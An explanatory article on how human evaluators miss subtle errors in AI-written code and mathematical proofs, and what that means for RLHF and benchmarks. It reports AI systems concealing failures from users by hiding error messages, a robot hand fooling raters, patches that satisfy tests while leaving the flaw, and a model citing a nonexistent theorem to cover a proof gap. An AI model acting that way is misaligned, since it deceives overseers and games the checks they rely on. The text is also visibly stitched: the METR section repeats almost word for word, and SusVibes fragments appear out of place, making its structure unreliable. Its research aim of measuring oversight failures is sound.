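# Errors that only close inspection reveals, and the limited attention of human evaluators

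## What is an error that shows only under close inspection?

People who check the output of AI systems notice some errors immediately and find others only after slow, careful work. The difference matters because developers use human judgements both to train AI models and to test them. For example, suppose someone asks an AI model for a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and the model returns one line of code that answers yes whenever the year is divisible by four. The line reads naturally and gives the right answer for 2023, 2024 and even 2000, the sort of years a person in a hurry would try. But the Gregorian calendar drops the leap day in century years that are not divisible by 400, so the function wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year.

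This is a *hidden error*, one that reviewers miss in a quick look but find in a careful check. An *obvious error* is one that most reviewers notice in a quick look, as they would if the function returned yes for 2023.

Whether an error counts as hidden depends on the code, the reviewer's skill and tools, and the *attention budget*, meaning the time and effort an evaluator can give to one output. A programmer who has repaired leap-year bugs before will probably recognise this one at a glance. A script that compares the function with a standard calendar for every year from 1800 to 2200 will find all four wrong answers in under a second. A reviewer with twenty seconds and no script will probably miss the error.

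In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran a critic model, an AI model that points out possible errors for a human reviewer, on answers from real OpenAI training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they decided it deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers without a critique marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, since the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers in the first group. Still, human reviewers could recognize a fair number of these errors once something pointed to them.

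### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers miss errors for at least four reasons, and a longer deadline cures only some of them.

The most obvious reason evaluators miss such errors is that they have too little time. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note that evaluators often earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them an incentive to cut corners, and that their attention fades. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) saw attention fade when annotators checked long AI-written research reports. The annotators concentrated well on the first several claims and then less well. Such a report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult one can take hours to settle.

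Too little expertise is a separate problem, and it can affect even specialists. In the same pilot work, researchers who specialised in training language models by reinforcement learning were often slower and less accurate when they checked a report on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. An outsider would consider both subjects the same field. More time helps here only if the reviewer can use it to learn the subject.

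Sometimes a reviewer lacks information that skill cannot replace. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of an AI assistant that installs software and redirects the error messages so that they never reach the screen. The user sees a clean log and cannot tell a successful installation from a concealed failure. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was meant to grasp an object and was trained on people's ratings of flat images. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight instead of towards the object, because the two looked alike on the screen. Casper and colleagues add that a shortage of time can have the same effect, since a log that nobody has time to read helps the reviewer no more than a missing one. Formal models can therefore treat a time limit as a kind of missing information.

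The remaining reason is that people stop searching before their time runs out. Radiologists have long known that finding one abnormality in an image makes them more likely to miss another. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sixty people who looked for faint faces in photographs of forests. Participants found a hard-to-see face 58.3% of the time when it was the only one in the scene, but 48.1% of the time when an otherwise identical scene also contained an easy one. Those who missed the hard face had searched for about 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing, but only 12.8 seconds if they had already found the easy one. Nobody exceeded the time limit. Working radiologists showed the same drop in detection.

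Researchers disagree about how much of the drop comes from stopping early. A 2021 review, *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, reports that the first direct test found no early stopping, since radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one. Other explanations are that a first find leads people to look for more of the same kind, or that it takes up attention they need to find the next. In the forest experiment, participants who searched longer after a first find tended to show a smaller drop, but the correlation was modest (−0.32). Early stopping probably contributes to the drop in some tasks but doesn't fully explain it in any. A code reviewer who has just found one bug is in a similar position, though these experiments didn't test code review.

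The reasons also occur together. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example, which is more than a quick look, but still overlooked many bugs. The researchers put this down mainly to short reviews with few comments, then to gaps in knowledge, such as of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. Readers of AI summaries have missed serious errors even with no time limit.

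### Two ways to count

Counting hidden errors requires a *reference judgement*, a careful judgement used to check quick ones. Researchers often call it a gold label.

The *quick-look miss rate* is the share of the errors found by careful checking that a quick look does not find. If a careful check finds 40 errors and a one-minute look found 26 of them, the look missed 14, and the quick-look miss rate is 14/40, or 35%. The *false approval rate* counts whole outputs instead: of the outputs that are wrong, it is the share that a reviewer accepts as right. If 30 outputs are wrong and the reviewer approves 12 of them, the rate is 40%. (It does not give the share of approved outputs that are wrong. If the reviewer also approved 70 correct outputs, only 12 of the 82 approvals, about 15%, would be mistakes.)

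Both figures could describe the same review, and they need not move together. Suppose that the 30 wrong outputs contain the 40 errors, and that the reviewer rejects any output after finding at least one error in it. The number of wrong outputs approved then depends on how the 14 missed errors are distributed. If most of them share an output with an error the reviewer found, as few as 4 wrong outputs are approved. If each is the only error in its output, 14 are approved. A quick-look miss rate of 35% is therefore compatible with a false approval rate anywhere from 13% to 47%.

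The measures also give different results when a reviewer rejects an output for a bad reason. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, had twelve AI models review 114 faulty and 114 correct modules of code that describes computer-chip circuits. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules, a false approval rate of 26%, but it met the stricter standard of naming the actual bug in its explanation for only 41% of them.

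A reviewer who rejects everything has a false approval rate of zero, so the rate means little without the rate of wrongful rejections. GPT-4.1, for example, approved fewer than 2% of the faulty modules in this test but also rejected 59% of the correct ones. The original papers use different names for the false approval rate. Mahmud calls it the "false acceptance rate", and others call it the false positive rate.

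### Planted errors, natural errors and wrong answer keys

To measure how many errors a reviewer misses, researchers can put errors into the material themselves, so that they know in advance where each *planted error* is. The evidence is mixed on whether people find planted errors about as often as they find the errors that AI systems make unprompted.

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into AI-written code, each of which a critic model had to miss at least some of the time. These bugs were harder to spot, and more severe on average, than the natural bugs they were compared with. Mahmud found that AI reviewers caught planted bugs more often than real ones. On 42 chip designs, the twelve models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs left by AI code generators, but only 9 of 504 bugs that a program had planted by changing a single operator or value. The method of planting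 seems to explain the difference, since a person trying to defeat a checker produces harder errors than a program that swaps one symbol.

Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites an experiment in which people found about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 70% when only one image in a hundred did. Tests with planted errors usually contain many of them, so reviewers may well seem more alert in these tests than they are in ordinary work, where most of what they read is correct.

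Natural errors have a different weakness, because researchers know only about the ones that somebody has found. The natural bugs in the study by McAleese and colleagues came from answers in which a human rater had already pointed out a clear problem, so they don't include errors that nobody noticed.

Reference judgements can themselves be wrong. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written reports on research questions the specialists had posed in their own fields. They mixed in claims with known answers, most of them planted errors, and paid the full fee only to specialists who did well on them. The specialists judged 60.8% of these claims correctly. The specialists then reviewed the claims in three more rounds, each time seeing an AI system's verdict and evidence, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%.

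The first round suggests that a second look alone would not have produced the gain, because no mistaken specialist moved to the right answer when the AI system's verdict was also wrong. Agreement between annotators does not show that their labels are correct, either. In the pilot work, Huang and colleagues found that a second annotator from a slightly different specialty frequently deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving the labels.

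When the careful check overlooks errors, the quick look appears better than it is. If ten more errors had escaped both checks in the example above, the true quick-look miss rate would be 24 out of 50, or 48%, instead of 35%. The opposite mistake is to label correct work as faulty, which makes the quick look appear worse than it is. Mahmud found that six of the 120 "faulty" modules in an early version of the test had failed only because of quirks in the simulation software. When reviewers miss few errors, a few wrong labels can greatly distort the measured miss rate, and those six accounted for half of all the apparent misses.

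Automatic tests can contain such errors too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an OpenAI audit from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming test for AI models, are broken. Some of its automatic checks reject working code over details that the instructions never mention, while others check so little that incomplete repairs pass. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI's earlier audit of the test's predecessor, examined the roughly a quarter of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had checks that reject correct solutions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that wrong labels also spread, because builders of new benchmarks copy them from older ones, and that they end up in training data.

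### Where human judgements enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Evaluators compare its outputs, typically two at a time, and each record of which one is better is a *preference label*. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these labels by scoring each output. Usually, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that score higher. The scores represent human approval rather than correctness, so if evaluators miss an error, their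 labels do not train the reward model to penalise it. RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training, and for tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers also use rewards from automatic checks of the answer.

*Red-teaming* means deliberately searching for inputs or situations in which a model behaves badly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as structured testing for flaws, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation, and adds that the field has not agreed on its scope or on how to judge its results. Red-teamers range from crowdworkers to doctors, lawyers and professional testers, and the exercises listed in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) had from fewer than a hundred to more than a thousand participants. Unlike a rater, who judges an output already on the screen, a red-teamer has to think of the input that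 brings the failure out, as a tester of the leap-year function has to think of 1900. A short testing period therefore limits both which failures occur and how closely anyone examines them.

How many of the errors in AI-generated code, proofs, images and summaries does a person miss when looking only briefly? When these quick judgements are used to train a model, which errors does the training remove, which does it leave alone, and which, if any, does it reward?

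## How many faults in AI-written code get past a quick review?

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that in three open-source projects, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests would still fail a careful human review. This figure shows how much the tests let through, but researchers have far less often measured how much a person misses in a quick review.

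AI-written code can go through three levels of inspection. Automatic tests run the code on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, usually within minutes. A colleague may then read the change briefly. In a full review, a maintainer (someone who helps decide which changes enter a project) checks whether the change solves the problem, breaks anything else, and leaves code that other programmers can work with later.

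### What the tests let through

Clumsy code that works is a nuisance to the next programmer but not an error like the leap-year one, so the share of test-passing changes that misbehave must be smaller than the share that maintainers reject.

The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more cases where its code passed the tests and still did not work properly. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes that would have failed the tests before failed only on quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved quality.

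METR also estimated the task length, measured by the time a person needs, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes when tests determined success and about 8 minutes when maintainers did.

There are reasons to think the comparison is hard on the agents.

The security tests also look mainly for one known hole per task, and a solution that passes them could contain others.

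In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used system for building websites. Some accounts have no usable password. The secure version runs a dummy check on them so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned an answer immediately for these accounts. The answer was correct, but an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames exist. To catch this, a reviewer would have to think about how long the code takes, and few people do that when they are only checking whether a login works.

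The repairs often added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers tested only six vulnerabilities and chose them for their complexity, so the results don't give a general failure rate. But such repairs could mislead a hurried reviewer, who sees a new safety check and passing tests.

### What a person misses when reading code

There is much less evidence on how many of these faults a human reader would catch in a short time. The ideal experiment would give reviewers a few minutes with AI-written code, then compare the number of faults they report with the number found in a long, careful check of the same code.

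METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 code changes written by AI agents, which are models that can open files, edit them and run commands. The five models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Their tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that OpenAI has since abandoned, partly because it had faulty checks and partly because its problems had leaked into training data.

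Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. It did not tell the maintainers which changes these were, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their review scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

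The "half" is the share of test-approved changes that a maintainer would reject. It differs from the false approval rate, which would also count the bad changes that the tests stopped. The maintainers' main reason for each rejection was that the change did not solve the problem, broke other code, or fell short of the project's standards for well-written code. Clumsy code that works is a nuisance to the next programmer, but it is not an error like the leap-year one. The share of test-passing changes that misbehave must therefore be smaller than the share that maintainers reject.

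The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more cases where its code passed the tests and did not work properly. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes that would have failed the tests with earlier models failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved that quality.

METR also estimated the task length, measured by the time a person needs, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing tests and about 8 minutes when it meant getting maintainers' approval.

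The comparison is in some ways hard on the agents, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after the first review. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. But it also made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although they would normally require tests.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 problems, it found only one where a valid solution had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit found many more such cases, but it looked at problems that models often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests. If METR's assumption is wrong, the models' overall review scores are too low, but the finding about changes that passed the tests is unaffected.

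An earlier and much smaller METR study, *Research Update* (2025), gives more detail about the faults. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's solutions passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the solutions closely and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

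Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the following counts are merely illustrative. One of the four still got the main function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and two had other quality problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took. The estimates are rough, and the people who made them were not the projects' maintainers.

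Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainer's standard into its FrontierCode benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require of a solution. A solution that breaks any essential requirement scores zero. Any other solution is scored by the weighted share of requirements it meets. Ordinary tests check some requirements, and an AI model judges others, such as readability. If the agent has to write tests, FrontierCode runs them on the original, faulty program to check that they fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the fault.

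In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 made an error that ordinary tests can't detect. The task was to create a single function through which a program would print all its warnings. The model used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The result on the screen is identical, so a test that checks only the output will pass. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go to the file.

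Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts more weight on failures of thoroughness, where a solution appears to do what the user asked but leaves a serious gap. For example, a user might report a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part. If an agent fixes only the reported bug, it has done what the user asked, but the program is still broken.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at the October 2026 launch, 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some models that had seemed close to the leaders fell far behind under the new version. Grok 4.7 dropped from 47.6% to 28.6%, while Claude Opus 5.5 dropped only from 54.6% to 45.5%. Stricter inspection may explain only part of these drops, because Cognition also made the tasks larger and drew them from more projects. The scores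 are not acceptance rates, since a solution can meet every essential requirement and still lose points for style. They suggest that much AI-written code falls short of a maintainer's standard, but they don't measure how much of the code that passes tests would meet it.

### Working programs that are insecure

Security faults are especially easy to miss because a program that contains one can still do everything its user asked for. A test of the requested feature passes, and a person who tries the program sees nothing wrong.

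*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting what the AI agent writes with little review. The paper's benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from real open-source projects. For each task, the researchers found a feature that a human programmer had written with a security hole that somebody later fixed. They removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again, and ran one set of tests to check that it worked and another to check for the old hole.

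Claude 4 Sonnet in an agent program called SWE-agent produced working code more often than any other combination of model and agent program. Its code worked for 57.0% of the tasks, but both worked and was secure for only 11.8%. Therefore, 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure ((57.0 − 11.8) / 57.0). Across all twelve combinations, this share ranged from 59% to 86%.

Later results cover newer models and other tasks. Endor Labs, a software security company, has extended SusVibes and publishes a ranking. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on two further sets of tasks. PatchEval-Gen has an agent add features to existing projects, and AutoBaxBench has it build the server side of a web application from scratch.

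| Model and agent program | Tasks | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | SusVibes | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-agent | SusVibes | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | SusVibes, extended version | 62.6% | 17.3% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor | SusVibes, extended version | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, mini-swe-agent | PatchEval-Gen | 58.3% | 13.3% | 77% |
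| Qwen 3.5 35B, mini-swe-agent | AutoBaxBench | 33.7% | 18.5% | 45% |

Newer models write working code much more often, but their working code is no safer. In the Endor Labs ranking, 45.3% of the solutions from Claude Sonnet 4 in the agent program Claude Code worked, and 6.1% both worked and were secure. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the same program, the figures were 78.2% and 10.6%. About 86% of each model's working solutions were insecure.

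The exact figures call for some caution. The Endor Labs snapshot with the GPT-5.4 result lists a security score of 7.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, not 11.2%. Compagna (2026), who writes for the company, also reports that some later scores were too high, partly because agents had found traces of the official fix in their files or reproduced it from their training data. After a correction, security scores were still far below function scores. Claude Fable 5.1 has since taken first place on both measures in the Endor Labs ranking.

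Zhao and colleagues chose tasks in which a human programmer had already made a security mistake. These tasks are riskier than ordinary ones, so the results don't show that four in five working AI programs in general have security holes. Qwen's much lower share on AutoBaxBench shows that the result depends heavily on the tasks. The security tests also check mainly for one known hole per task, so a solution that passes them could contain others.

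In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used system for building websites. Some accounts have no usable password. For these, the secure version runs a dummy check so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version immediately returned the correct answer, but an attacker who times the replies could use the difference to find out which usernames exist. To notice this, a reviewer has to consider how long the code takes as well as what it returns.

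Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid did not help much. The share of tasks with code that was both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share with working code fell slightly. When the agent had to pick the likely weaknesses itself from a list, it chose about seven types per task and still often left out the right one.

Wang and colleagues studied the steps agents took before producing working but insecure code. Qwen 3.5 35B was less than half as likely as GPT 5.6 Sol, a stronger model, to plan and test for the task's security risk. Qwen tended to stop once the feature's tests passed. Training that included practice at spotting risks and writing security tests, followed by hints about the specific danger, reduced the insecure share of its working code from 45% to 30% on AutoBaxBench, but only from 77% to 74% on PatchEval-Gen.

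Similar faults appear when the agent's only job is to repair a security hole. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write repairs for six serious vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without making the program behave incorrectly. They often added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Six vulnerabilities are too few to establish a general failure rate, and the researchers deliberately picked complex ones. Still, a hurried reviewer who sees a new safety check and passing tests could easily accept such a repair.

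### What a person misses when reading code

There is much less evidence on how many of these faults a human reader would catch in a short time. The ideal experiment would give reviewers a few minutes with AI-written code and compare the faults they report with those found by a long, careful check of the same code. The METR, FrontierCode and SusVibes studies instead compare tests with a stricter standard, and a quick human reading could be better or worse than the tests.

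In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. They also showed answers to twelve programmers, who overlooked the incorrect information 39% of the time. This figure measures what readers miss, using the researchers' own analysis as the reference. But it comes from very few readers and a model that is now several generations old. The study also did not compare short readings with long ones, so it can't show how many of the mistakes a longer look would have caught.

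The participants still preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time and liked them for being comprehensive and well written. A hurried reader sees few reasons to check a wrong answer written in confident, tidy prose.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and worked harder on their requests produced fewer security holes. The study implies that people let the assistant's errors through, but it doesn't measure quick review, because the participants were writing the code and no one was assigned to review it.

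Wen and colleagues gave reviewers of AI-written programs a time limit, though their experiment mainly studied the effect of RLHF. More time doesn't completely solve the problem. In a study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes per example and still missed bugs that a critic model could point out.

*Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (Fagan, 1976), published long before AI-written code, describes a method in which a small team at IBM went through code together after each member had studied it alone. The teams covered about 150 lines an hour. In one business program, inspections of the design and the code caught 82% of all the errors found during development.

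Thirty years later SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, studied 2,500 reviews at Cisco for *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006). When reviewers read faster than about 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. The company advised people to review no more than 400 lines at a time and to stop after about an hour. But nobody checked the same code again slowly, so we don't know what share of the defects the fast reviewers missed. Part of the pattern may also arise because simple code is faster to read and has fewer defects.

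These speeds give a rough idea of how much work it takes to review AI-written code. The reference solution to a SusVibes task averages 175 lines. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer needs 26 minutes to read it. At the pace of Fagan's teams, the reading takes 70 minutes and requires several people.

Teams that use AI heavily seem to have more to review. Faros AI (2025), which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* that developers on such teams merged 98% more changes, while review time rose by 91%. Longer review times can mean that changes wait longer for a reviewer, rather than that reviewers read them more closely. The finding is also a correlation in a vendor's data, and it doesn't show whether reviewers now miss more faults.

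### What a full review lets through

A maintainer's full review is the strictest of the three levels, but it is still an imperfect standard. The maintainers in METR's 2026 study rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. On average, they rated the rejected changes about 90% of the way to acceptable. Much of the disagreement was probably about final details of style and design, where competent reviewers may differ on whether to ask for a correction.

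Full reviews also miss real errors. Every SusVibes task is based on a security hole that a human programmer wrote and that entered a real project despite whatever review the code received. While Cognition was preparing FrontierCode 2.0, its checks often found subtle cases that the projects' accepted solutions did not handle. An AI agent found a security vulnerability in one accepted solution, and Cognition confirmed it and reported it to the maintainers. A comparison of quick reviews with maintainers' verdicts would not have counted that vulnerability as an error.

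## How often do wrong AI proofs look right to a mathematician?

There is still no good measurement of how often a hurried mathematician accepts a wrong AI proof. The best evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems unpublished research problems and experts grade the proofs. In June 2026, its referees judged that 22 of 39 AI solutions fell short of an acceptable proof. The referees read carefully, and the project did not record their first impressions. But their reports describe where the proofs went wrong, and many of the faults were in places that a hurried reader would probably skip.

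### Why one false step is enough

Each step in a proof has to follow from earlier ones, so even one false step means the proof doesn't establish its conclusion. A program with a bug, by contrast, can still give the right answer most of the time, like the leap-year function that fails only in a few century years.

The false step can also look routine. If a and b are equal and nonzero, multiplying both sides of a = b by a gives a² = ab, and subtracting b² gives a² − b² = ab − b². Factoring both sides gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b), and cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b. Since a equals b, this means 2b = b, or 2 = 1. The mistake is cancelling a − b, which is zero, because that means dividing by zero. Here the reader knows to look for an error because the result is absurd. A research proof usually ends with a statement that experts find plausible, so they get no such warning from its conclusion.

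A long proof is more likely to contain an error, and the error is harder to find. If a proof has 200 steps, and each has an independent 99.5% chance of being correct, the whole proof has a 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being correct. If exactly one step is false and a reader checks 20 steps at random, the reader has only a 10% chance of finding it. Mathematicians skim the routine parts and concentrate on the hard ones instead of choosing steps at random, but this works only if the author has written out the hard steps.

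### Checking the answer instead of the proof

Many tests of AI mathematics avoid the problem by grading only a final answer. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days. Each answer is a whole number or a formula, so a program can grade it. IMProofBench, another private test, requires research-level proofs. A program can grade some of its subquestions, but human experts still have to check the full proof.

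A program that compares answers can't detect when a model has reached the right number through faulty reasoning. It can also mark a correct solution as a failure if the answer key is wrong, just as the faulty tests in SWE-bench rejected working code. In 2026, Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, reviewed the benchmark and flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human experts had written these problems, so closer inspection can uncover serious errors in their work too.

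### The first two batches of First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each question with a proof of roughly five pages or less, and kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions with AI. They had no formal grading scheme. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, AI models together solved at least six of the ten, but the organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

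It was also hard to tell how much of the work people had done. Scientific American reported that several outside submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts to present. People who pick the most convincing of several proofs will discard those with obvious errors but may keep one with a hidden error.

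For the second batch, the organisers ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times and combine or check the results. Each system had up to 24 hours and received no human help. One solution was lost to a technical fault, leaving 39.

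Thirty expert referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names and sent each solution to two or three referees. They then combined each solution's recommendations into one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | All disagreements concern style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
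| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that may not be salvageable | 19 |

Referees graded a proof as needing minor rather than major revisions if they were confident that a competent mathematician could fix the gap and did not need to see the correction themselves. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least this grade, even if it was poorly written or lacked citations.

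Seventeen solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Some of the 17 contained errors, because "minor revisions" could mean a real mathematical gap as well as a missing citation. ProofCouncil, a harness from the IMProofBench team, had six passes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from UCLA had five each, and a harness from Princeton, whose run had technical faults, had one.

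### What the failed proofs looked like

Some of the 22 failed solutions were easy to recognize as wrong or incomplete. At least five contained an admission that the proof was incomplete. Others were attempts to prove the opposite of the right answer, an error that is obvious to a referee who knows the answer but may not be to anyone else.

The more deceptive of the failed AI solutions tended to work through the routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, which Abouzaid and colleagues call a recurring theme of the referee reports. Sometimes a solution justified a key claim only by "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result. The referees found one solution, to a problem about matroids (abstract models of dependence), generally lucid, but its most important step was a single vague paragraph citing well-known works that had no bearing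 on the claim.

A reader who checks a few random passages of such a proof will probably find nothing wrong, because most of the pages contain correct, detailed routine work. The missing step takes up little space, and a citation makes it look as if someone else has already proved it.

Going by the editors' summaries, at least eight of the 22 failed solutions covered a decisive gap with a citation or an appeal to known results. In the clearest case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had to prove a geometric inequality posed by the mathematician Larry Guth. It cited a theorem that was essentially the inequality itself, attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers, and easily deduced the result. The paper contains no such theorem, but a reader who checked only the deduction would have found no error.

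Another solution by the same model had a subtler fault. The problem was to decide whether a certain random process can have more than one invariant measure, a probability distribution that does not change as the process runs. The solution needed a property to hold at every point, but the result it cited guarantees it only at *almost* every point, which allows exceptions. The solution labelled this property the "key point". The editors remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

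Some correct proofs looked bad. One described its strategy in a way that a referee considered misleading at best, although the technical details were all correct. Another repeatedly used "admissible" without defining it. A third had technical arguments so tangled that a referee found it hard to check line by line. Someone who judged by the writing would have accepted some wrong proofs and rejected some correct ones.

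The referees disagreed mainly about how serious a fault was. For one solution, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other "minor revisions". For another, which relied on a "fact" that was not in the literature, they debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. They thought the fact was probably true but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. The editors' summaries don't describe any case where one referee would have passed a proof that another would have failed.

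That is encouraging, but the referees were not fully independent. They worked at the same meeting and could ask one another mathematical questions, but only for clarification. They may also have missed the same kinds of errors.

The editors also used quick opinions from the problems' authors to help decide how many referees a solution needed. In a future batch, recording a quick verdict on each proof before the full review could directly measure the false approval rate.

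### The third batch

First Proof (2026) published its third set of results on 14 October. Five systems attempted ten new problems, and thirty referees again graded anonymous solutions over two days. ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. One system used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and all of that system's solutions contained major errors.

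The frontier systems had clearly improved, so the June failure rate is already out of date. Combining the two sets of results into one failure rate would still be a mistake. The problems were new, and their human proofs could now be up to 12 pages instead of eight. The systems were also mostly different. The third batch included one with an open-weight model, which lowers the overall success rate but is not evidence about the leading models.

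The grading also changed. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that an average of 0.5 or more counted as correct. An average score cannot be converted exactly into one of the four June verdicts, which the editors reached after reading the referees' reports.

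The third batch also introduced negative scores, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. This changes which proofs the referees see. Suppose a system can solve five problems out of ten. If it submits a proof for every problem, half of its proofs are wrong. If it withholds four of the five wrong ones, only one in six is wrong, although it has solved no more problems. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left some problems unanswered.

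The comparison in First Proof also needs a small adjustment. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil answered two more problems correctly than in June, which implies seven correct answers in June. ProofCouncil passed only six then, so the count apparently includes the problem it lost to the technical fault, which the editors thought it would probably have solved.

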